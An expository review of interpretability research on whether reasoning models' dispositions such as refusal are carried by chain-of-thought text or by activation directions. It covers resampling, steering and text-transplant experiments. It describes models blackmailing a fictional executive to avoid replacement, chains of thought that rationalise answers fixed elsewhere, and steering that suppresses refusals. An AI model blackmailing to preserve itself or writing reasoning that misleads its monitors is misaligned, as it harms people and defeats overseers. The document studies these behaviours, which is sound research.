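# Whether a reasoning model's dispositions are carried in its chain of thought or in activation directions

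## How a reasoning model carries information from one token to the next

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem at length in writing before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, or simply the reasoning text. An ordinary chat model will also reason in writing if a user asks, but developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to do so. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning text only indirectly, through what the text contributes to rewarded answers.

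A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as refusing harmful requests, flattering the user, or pursuing a goal the developers did not intend. People who want to detect bad dispositions can read the reasoning text themselves or have a second model, called a chain-of-thought monitor, read it. They can also examine the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token position. Work on chat models suggested that traits such as refusal or malice correspond to a few directions in the space of activations, but it is unclear how far that applies to models that write thousands of words before they act. A tool that acts on one direction may fail to remove a disposition if the written reasoning carries much of it. If the activations settle everything early, a monitor is reading text that describes the model's decision but does not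 shape it. Which evidence could distinguish these cases depends on how text and activations produce each other.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

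The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt gives the same text every time. More often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The same prompt then leads to different chains of thought on different runs, and an early difference can grow because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

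Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a numerical encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

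$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where the two added terms come from the layer's attention part and its feed-forward part. After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$.

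*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it. It is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts of the space without interfering with each other.

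Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward part of a layer works on one position at a time. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the information it extracts from the residual streams at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. For example, when a model writing out a calculation has to use a subtotal from forty lines earlier, a head can place most of its weight on the subtotal's position and copy the number to the current position.

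At each token, the model can attend only to that token and earlier ones, and each layer can use only what lower layers have produced. Information therefore moves forward through the text and upward through the layers. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the sampled token, which enters at the first layer on the next forward pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The sampled token carries little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a residual vector holds thousands of numbers.

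### The text as the state of the computation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build a general account on this fact. They treat the model as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes a token sequence and returns one new token. The user's input is $S_0$, and each cycle applies

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token follows the old sequence. (Sampling makes the function random. Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the call, which removes the difficulty.) On this account the sequence $S_k$ is the only thing that persists between cycles, and it alone fixes what the next cycle can compute.

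Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. To make progress, the person would write down intermediate results but not every mental step behind them, and might well use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The person can therefore continue the work from what is on the board, even though the board is not a record of how they did it.

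Unlike the person in the analogy, who sees only words, a real transformer uses attention to read the residual streams at earlier positions. These hold the results of earlier computation, including a good deal that was never output as words. The software stores the relevant part of those results in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Levy and colleagues reply that the cache adds nothing in principle, since the model would recompute exactly the same values from the tokens. That is correct under two conditions that matter for researchers' experiments.

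The same words can have different activations depending on the text before them, so the visible text determines a model's activations only if none of the earlier text has been removed. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then lose access to the block. An average block in their training data has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. The model keeps the summary's cached activations, which were computed while the block was still in view. When the researchers recomputed those activations without the blocks, with the visible text unchanged, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points.

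The other condition is that nobody has tampered with the activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "programming", to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the fixed first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a prompt explaining how a model could have access to such information, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the explanation, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the difference must have travelled through the cache. This was a chat-style coding model and the injection was artificial, but the result matters for steering experiments because switching the steering off does not remove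 its effects unless the cache is also recomputed.

### Directions and steering

A direction is a single vector in activation space whose presence goes with a trait. The usual way to find one is to subtract two averages. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, did this for refusal in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They collected 100 harmful instructions that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream $x^{(l)}(t)$ at layer $l$ for each instruction $t$, at the last of the tokens that mark the end of the instruction. The direction is the difference in means:

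$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(t)$$

Averaging over a set of instructions removes the details of each one and keeps everything they have in common. But harmful instructions differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in drawing a refusal, and Yang and colleagues cite work showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

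Steering means adding the direction to the activations, or taking it out, while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this $r$, a positive value pushes the model towards refusal and a negative value towards compliance. Yang and colleagues apply the change at one layer and at every token position. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output, so a careful experiment also needs a control. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares each direction it tests with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it.

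The same vector can be used in a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. The simplest kind of probe measures how far an activation $a$ points along a direction $v$, which is $\langle v, a\rangle / \lVert v\rVert$.

Refusal became the standard case after Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One prompt elicits a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and an opposite prompt suppresses it. A judge model discards answers that don't match their prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers that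 remain. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, the paper reports that usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and that vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction may therefore be enough to change a behaviour even if other directions are also involved in it.

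### Why text and activations are not rival containers

A reasoning model stores its dispositions in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Unlike the text and the activations, the weights persist from one conversation to the next, as dispositions do. Given the weights, and leaving tampering aside, the text so far determines every activation, and the activations determine the probabilities of the next token. The model then adds a token drawn from those probabilities to the text, and the process repeats.

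Some further consequences follow if one writes $c$ for a chain of thought and $y$ for a behaviour, such as complying with a request:

$$P(y\mid S_0)=\sum_c P(c\mid S_0)\,P(y\mid S_0,c)$$

The left-hand side is the model's tendency on a given prompt. The right-hand side splits it into the chains of thought that the model is likely to write and what it does after each of them. Suppose someone runs the same prompt a hundred times and the model complies in sixty. The activations at the end of the prompt were the same in every run, so they cannot explain why one run ended in compliance and another in refusal. The difference came from the tokens sampled in the reasoning or the answer. A probe on the prompt's activations can at best predict the sixty per cent compliance rate.

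One open question is how much of a model's response is determined before the reasoning starts and how much depends on which tokens it happens to sample. The answer can differ from prompt to prompt. If a model refuses a prompt in all of a hundred runs, the refusal is in a sense determined in advance, unlike when the runs split sixty-forty between refusing and not refusing. Even then, the model may refuse every time because its reasoning leads to refusal in every run.

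A single direction extracted at one position, such as the end of the prompt, may not describe the model's state two thousand tokens later. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured eight directions at every step of the reasoning in four models, three of them reasoning models. A direction for interpreting the problem dominated at the start and one for committing to an answer dominated at the end, a change that a measurement at any single point would have missed. This evidence is limited because random directions predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as the eight chosen ones did, and because the chosen directions represented working styles, such as planning and verifying, rather than values.

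Even if the text carries the disposition, a human may not be able to read it there. Levy and colleagues give an example. A process that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another process could add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think that current models mostly use words as people do, since they learned from human text. Levy and colleagues also suggest that pretraining might keep a model's use of words close to the ordinary one. The two groups disagree about how far to rely on this tendency, and the formula for $S_{k+1}$ can't be used to settle this.

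A disposition is "carried in the text" if its effect persists when an experimenter keeps the reasoning text but removes whatever internal cause originally produced it.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

According to the first hypothesis, the tokens that the model samples while reasoning determine the outcome, which the activations at the end of the prompt have not yet fixed. On this view, a direction that a probe finds late in the reasoning mostly reflects what the text already contains.

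The opposite view is that an early activation direction determines the answer and the chain of thought only justifies it. Cox and colleagues found evidence for this in five instruction-tuned chat models answering yes-or-no questions. Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding the probe direction during generation often flipped the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that supported the new one. One of them justified its new answer to a sports question by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models that choose whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a linear probe could predict the choice before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. Steering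 along that direction changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the change.

A third possibility is a feedback loop, in which activation along a direction biases the text and the text then restores that activation. Suppose something pushes the activations slightly towards compliance. Tokens that lean that way become a little more probable, and the software samples some of them. Every later position can then attend to those tokens, which shifts its activations towards compliance too, even if the original push has stopped. Yang and colleagues, who tested only one small model, interpret their steering results along these lines, writing that steering "biases the CoT generation process", which then drives the answer.

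The hypotheses imply different results for four kinds of experiment. In resampling, the model regenerates everything after a chosen point many times, while for a transplant the experimenter inserts text from one condition into a run under another.

| Experiment | The text decides | An early direction decides | Direction and text reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the reasoning from the same prompt | Outcomes vary, and what the model wrote predicts them | Nearly all runs end alike, whatever the text contains | Outcomes lean one way and firm up as the text grows |
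| Probe at the end of the prompt | Predicts little | Predicts the outcome well | Predicts a tendency, and later probes do better |
| Steer, but keep the original reasoning text | The answer hardly changes | The answer flips | The answer changes in some cases, against resistance from the text |
| Transplant text written under steering into an unsteered run | The new behaviour persists in full | The old behaviour returns | Part of the new behaviour persists, and the direction reappears in the activations |

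An early probe that predicts well is weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems, because it would also predict well if the prompt reliably led to one kind of reasoning and that reasoning determined the decision. Only the interventions in the last two rows of the table can distinguish these two cases.

The same hypothesis need not be right for every behaviour. In the experiments of Cox and colleagues, the early probes did worst on logical deduction, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on that task, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. On spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added little for most of the models, the probes were almost perfect. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on that task with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time, so an answer that is fixed before the reasoning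 begins can still be changed by the text.

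## Measuring how much the written reasoning decides

Resampling is the only experiment in the table that doesn't need access to the activations. Chains of thought for the same prompt differ only in their randomly sampled tokens, so if the model nearly always refuses after one chain and nearly always complies after another, the difference in wording caused the difference in behaviour.

### Resampling whole chains of thought

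Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied the method to refusal. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it write five independent chains of thought.
2. Freeze each chain and sample five answers after it, which makes up to 25 answers per prompt.
3. Score every answer for compliance.
4. Compare the spread of all the prompt's scores with the spread of the scores that follow a single chain.

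The experiments used 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, some plainly harmful and some borderline. The comparison of spreads included 500 additional borderline prompts, because one of the models refused so much of the original set. Three of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are distilled, which means developers trained a small model to imitate the output of a larger reasoning model. The fourth is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought.

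A judge model read the prompt and the answer, but not the reasoning. It recorded whether the answer was a refusal (1 or 0) and rated how specific and how convincing it was, and a formula combined the three:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 and full compliance scores 1. The judge was a copy of gpt-oss-20b, though its scores on 200 answers were close to those of the benchmark's usual judge.

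The measure of spread is the standard deviation. Take a prompt with two chains, where every answer after one chain scores 0 and every answer after the other scores 1. Given a particular chain, the scores do not vary, so the spread is 0. Given only the prompt, the average is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the spread is 0.5. The same point holds in general for the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which splits exactly into two parts:

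$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid c]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score and $c$ is the chain. The term $\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid c)]$ is the average variance that remains once the chain is fixed, and $\mathrm{Var}_c(\mathbb{E}[s\mid c])$ is the variance that comes from which chain the model wrote. In the example, the total variance is 0.25, all of it from the choice of chain.

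Averaged over all prompts, the spread fell in every model once the chain was fixed:

| Model | Mean compliance score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would occur even if the chain had no effect. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of its 25 answers and complies fully in one. The spread of all 25 scores is 0.196. Four of the five chains have a spread of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within a chain is 0.08. That is less than half the overall spread, although a single differing answer is no evidence that the chain matters. Shuffling each prompt's answers at random among its chains would give a fair baseline. Without one, it is hard to judge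 the distilled models' averages, which fell by between 38% and 49%. The 93% fall in gpt-oss-20b is too large to be explained this way.

Individual prompts provide better evidence. On one prompt, the distilled Llama model refused in all five answers sampled after each of three chains of thought, and complied fully in all five answers after each of the other two. If all 25 answers were independent coin tosses, the five answers after each chain would agree with one another on about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with nearly this pattern in each of the two models they studied further. For those prompts, the sampled reasoning determines whether the model refuses. But they are a small selection from 2,446 prompts, and on many others, especially in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the model refused every time.

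### When every chain ends the same way

Even if a model always refuses a prompt, it may not have decided to refuse before it began to reason, as Yamaguchi and colleagues warn in a footnote. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found mixed behaviour on between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. They treat the remaining prompts as cases where the model had in effect decided in advance, which consistent behaviour alone does not show.

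A model that multiplies two four-digit numbers in writing may reach the same product in all of a hundred runs, yet be unable to give the product without the working. The answer is predictable from the prompt, but the model computes it in the text. Refusal can work the same way. A model that has learned to recall a safety policy and apply it might recall the same rule in every chain and reach the same verdict every time. The term $\mathrm{Var}_c(\mathbb{E}[s\mid c])$ is then zero, because it compares the chains the model is likely to write with one another, not with a very unlikely chain or with no chain at all.

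Small samples are another difficulty. Kortukov and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt. Even if all ten have the same outcome, the other outcome could still occur in up to 26% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If different resampled chains reliably lead to different outcomes, the reasoning text must have made a difference. But if they all lead to the same outcome, the text may or may not have mattered, so an argument that the model decided early needs separate evidence, such as the early probes and steering that Esakkiraja and colleagues used together.

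### Finding the sentence that settles the outcome

Resampling can also show where in a chain the likely outcome changes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a version that restarts the model at every token to find "forking tokens", single tokens after which the likely outcome changes sharply. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to whole sentences, which take less compute to test and are easier to interpret. This version splits a finished chain into sentences. The model completes the prompt many times with no reasoning supplied, then with the first sentence supplied, then with the first two, and so on to the end. Each completion is called a rollout. A sentence's effect is the change in the distribution of outcomes when it is added to the prefix.

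An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. This underrates sentences that affect the answer only through later steps. Suppose a solution depends on a calculation that the model always carries out near the end. Forced answers stay wrong until the calculation appears, so the plan that led to it seems to have had no effect. Resampling, which lets the model continue freely, rates the plan as important and the calculation as much less so, because the model would have done the calculation anyway. Bogdan and colleagues found this reversal in a distilled 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard mathematics problems, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Calculations looked most important under forced answers, but under resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, mattered more than calculations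 or recalled facts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the sentence-level method to 32 prompts for each of two models, with ten rollouts per prefix. They had selected prompts whose scores varied widely overall but hardly at all within a chain, so the spread had to start high and end near zero. The experiment could show only how it fell in between. The spread collapsed near the start of the chain in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after a single sentence, but shrank gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20b.

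Yamaguchi and colleagues took first sentences from the distilled model's own chains of thought, supplied each one as a prefix and sampled 15 completions. Sentences with almost the same meaning had opposite effects. The model mostly complied after openings that treated the task as something it was trying to work out for itself, and almost always refused after openings that noted somebody else was asking. For one prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 after an opening of the first kind and 0.00 after one of the second. However, some openings of the first kind led to mixed results or mostly to refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the association from their common teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test the teacher.

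In the distilled Llama model, then, the text can determine the outcome without anything that resembles deliberation. The opening sentence settles the outcome, much as the first few words of a reply do in a chat model, and someone reading the chain for bad arguments would find nothing wrong at that point. The gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b fits better with a model weighing a request as it writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues wonder whether imitation teaches a student model the form of deliberation without its function. Their comparison cannot settle this, because the two models also differ in size and safety training. It still gives reason to be careful with results from distilled models, including Yang and colleagues' steering of refusal in this same 8-billion-parameter Llama.

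With few rollouts, sampling noise can also look like a turning point. Kortukov and colleagues give an example in which a chain beginning "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70% of the time and one beginning "Alright, so I need to" only 40% of the time. With ten rollouts for each, the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 21 points. The difference between the 0.98 and 0.00 that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured is far larger than this noise.

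In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using nearly two billion tokens of rollouts from two 8-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. They found that the error falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. With hundreds of rollouts at each position, most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes. To save computation, they detected the sharp changes and pooled the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 rollouts per position, pooling improved the estimates about as much as collecting 3.3 times as many rollouts. Pooling gave slightly worse estimates than the raw counts around the largest jumps, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to measure.

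### Plans and declared values in a blackmail scenario

Refusal is a simple disposition that a chain of thought often states outright. A goal such as self-preservation is harder to identify, because a model may state the goal but not act on it, or act on it without stating it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affect what a model does, using a scenario that Lynch and colleagues had devised earlier that year. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model and replace it with another system. Some models use the affair to blackmail the executive.

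For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. A judge model sorted the final responses into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Another automatic labeller sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or declaring self-preservation. The importance of a sentence $S_i$ is

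$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the sentence stays in the chain and $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the model writes a replacement $T_i$ and continues from there. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ discards replacements that mean much the same as the original, since swapping a sentence for its paraphrase tests nothing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

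On this measure, all the kinds of sentence came out about equally important. The trouble is that a reasoning model often repeats itself. If the experimenter removes an idea at one point, the model may write it again five sentences later, and the removal then seems to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore measured what they call resilience. They regenerate the chain from the sentence in question, search the new text for the closest match in meaning, regenerate again from that match, and count the rounds until the idea no longer returns. A stricter measure of importance then uses only rollouts in which the idea never came back:

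$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\,T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Declarations of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. They also had negligible importance on the stricter measure, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% would give about 0.003 if only two outcomes were possible. Planning sentences, such as a decision to email the executive and threaten exposure, scored higher. Inserting extra declarations of self-preservation into the chains barely changed the blackmail rate.

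The measure itself partly produces the result for planning. It counts only rollouts in which nothing resembling a plan to blackmail reappears, and almost by definition those rollouts don't end in blackmail. The self-preservation result is less affected by this selection, because sentences about self-preservation are easy to remove and requiring their absence excludes few rollouts. The model blackmailed about as often without them.

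Macar and colleagues favour the view that the declarations are mostly rationalisations and that a wish to survive does not drive the blackmail. However, something like a survival goal may be at work without being written down. Resampling compares chains that contain a sentence with chains that do not, while the prompt and weights stay the same. A tendency that comes from the weights and affects the choice of every sentence would be present in both sets of chains, so the comparison would miss it. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding from black-box measures and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in these models.

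Plans differ from general values because later steps have to use them. To write a threatening email, the model first has to decide whom to threaten, with what, and what to demand. It has to work through a long series of dependent steps like these in the text. A general value can affect which facts the model brings up and which options it pursues without being written down. If that is right, the reasoning text should reveal plans more reliably than values, and the absence of a stated bad motive is weak evidence that the model has none.

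Another experiment by Macar and colleagues illustrates how an unstated disposition can act through ordinary sentences. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a man or a woman and a Black or a White candidate. Racial and gender biases are almost never mentioned in a chain of thought. For each résumé, they grouped the sentences from the chains into 32 clusters and measured how much the "yes" rate changed after a sentence from each cluster. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by up to 7.5 percentage points, while for one résumé a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

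The names changed how often such sentences appeared. Across eight résumés, those differences in frequency accounted on average for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and White male candidates. This figure comes from a regression that was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés, and it cannot rule out that the sentences accompanied the bias without causing it. Macar and colleagues found a similarly gradual influence when they moved reasoning written under a misleading hint into a prompt without the hint.

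### Why inserted text understates the influence of reasoning

Before resampling became common, researchers usually tested reasoning text by inserting a sentence of their own, or replacing an existing one, and checking whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the text seemed to have no effect on the answer. Macar and colleagues argue that the edit itself is often the reason the answer stays the same. They call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

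The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a related one where the model may act as a whistleblower and expose private information. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, proposed alternatives or otherwise encouraged the model to reconsider. The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' chains of thought or from the same model's chains in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate a batch of candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

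Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose the insertion points at random.

In the blackmail scenario, the text around each insertion suggests that the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones. But its immediate plan shifted about as often, after 62% to 65% of off-policy sentences and 67% of on-policy ones. A difference of a few points can hardly explain such a large difference in outcomes. More likely, the model often responds to an off-policy sentence at first and then returns to its earlier plan. Macar and colleagues describe this as error correction triggered by the unfamiliar text.

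A simpler reason to distrust off-policy edits, whatever the mechanism, is that a handwritten sentence creates a chain whose probability, $P(c\mid S_0)$, is close to zero. The model's behavior after that sentence is real, but it contributes almost nothing to the model's overall tendency on the prompt. On-policy resampling draws from the chains that do contribute. However, a sentence the model writes to express doubt may also mention a particular rule or risk, and the measured effect is that of the whole sentence, not the doubt alone.

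Noticing the tampering probably does not explain why models resist foreign text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. When the prompt warned that someone might have altered the reasoning, the models detected changes only modestly more often than chance, even drastic changes such as deleting the last half of the chain. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

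Models seem able to resist inserted reasoning without explicitly detecting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models reasoning that argued against their own stable preferences on trivial questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 49% of cases, and in about half of those it still identified the inserted text as its own when asked afterwards. For closed models such as Opus, the inserted reasoning had to go in the visible response, so the setting only approximates real hidden reasoning. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its own preference.

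G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models recognize their own text in a way that might help explain this. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens and high when the probability is spread over many. Entropy was three to four times lower when the text so far was the model's own. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. A model's predictions are therefore more spread out after a sentence it didn't write, which could make it more likely to drop the new idea in that sentence. G. and Lindsey did not test this on reasoning models or on decisions like blackmail.

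Text the model didn't write sometimes has a strong effect. The misleading arguments in Cox and colleagues' experiment often changed the answer, perhaps because they replaced the whole argument and left the model no earlier reasoning to return to. Macar and colleagues found another exception when they repeated their insertions on mathematics problems. The model carried on unaffected after 32% of the on-policy sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

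## Separating text from activations by swapping them

Resampling changes only the reasoning text, but steering changes both the model's activations and the text it writes, so either change could cause a new answer. Experimenters can separate the two effects by saving the text from a steered run and feeding it to the model without steering, or the reverse.

### Crossing steering with text

Suppose a model refuses a request. An experimenter runs it once normally and saves the reasoning text, $c_0$, then runs it again with steering towards compliance and saves the new text, $c_1$. The experimenter then feeds each text back into the model, once with steering on and once with it off, and has the model write only the final answer. The most informative of these four combinations is the unsteered model reading $c_1$. It computes its activations afresh from the words, so the earlier steering can influence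 the answer only by having changed the text.

Write $Y(s,c)$ for the share of requests that the model complies with, where $s$ is 1 with steering and 0 without. The effects are then

$$\text{steering alone}=Y(1,c_0)-Y(0,c_0)$$

$$\text{text alone}=Y(0,c_1)-Y(0,c_0)$$

$$\text{interaction}=Y(1,c_1)-Y(1,c_0)-Y(0,c_1)+Y(0,c_0)$$

The interaction is zero if the two effects simply add, and positive if they achieve more together than their sum.

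Yang and colleagues ran all four combinations with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, none of which they had used to find the refusal direction. The model refused every one of them under normal conditions. The compliance rates were:

| | Original text, which leads to refusal | Text written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0% | 48% |
| **Steering** | 39% | 94% |

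Steering alone raises compliance by 39 points, and the text alone raises it by 48. If the two effects simply added, together they would give 87% compliance. The observed rate is 94%, so the interaction is 7 points. The order of the comparison makes little difference. Steering adds 46 points instead of 39 when the new text is already in place, and the new text adds 55 instead of 48 when steering is already on. The text therefore carries about half of the compliance that steering produced (48 of 94 points).

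The seven-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. With 100 requests, the interaction has a standard error of about 7 points if one treats the conditions as separate samples. The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test examples. The steered figures also come from the best of several settings that Yang and colleagues tried on the same requests, which tends to inflate them.

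Steering and the text may work on different requests or on the same ones, even though their separate rates nearly add up to the combined rate. If there were no overlap, the 39 refusals overturned by steering and the 48 overturned by the text would account for 87 of the 94. But the same easy requests might give way to either method, and in the extreme case all 39 are among the 48, and the other 46 needed steering and the new text together. The published rates fit both cases, and only the results for individual requests could distinguish them. If steering and text each had an independent chance of overturning a refusal, the combined rate would be $1-0.61\times0.52$, or 68%. By that standard, 94% is a strong sign that they reinforce each other.

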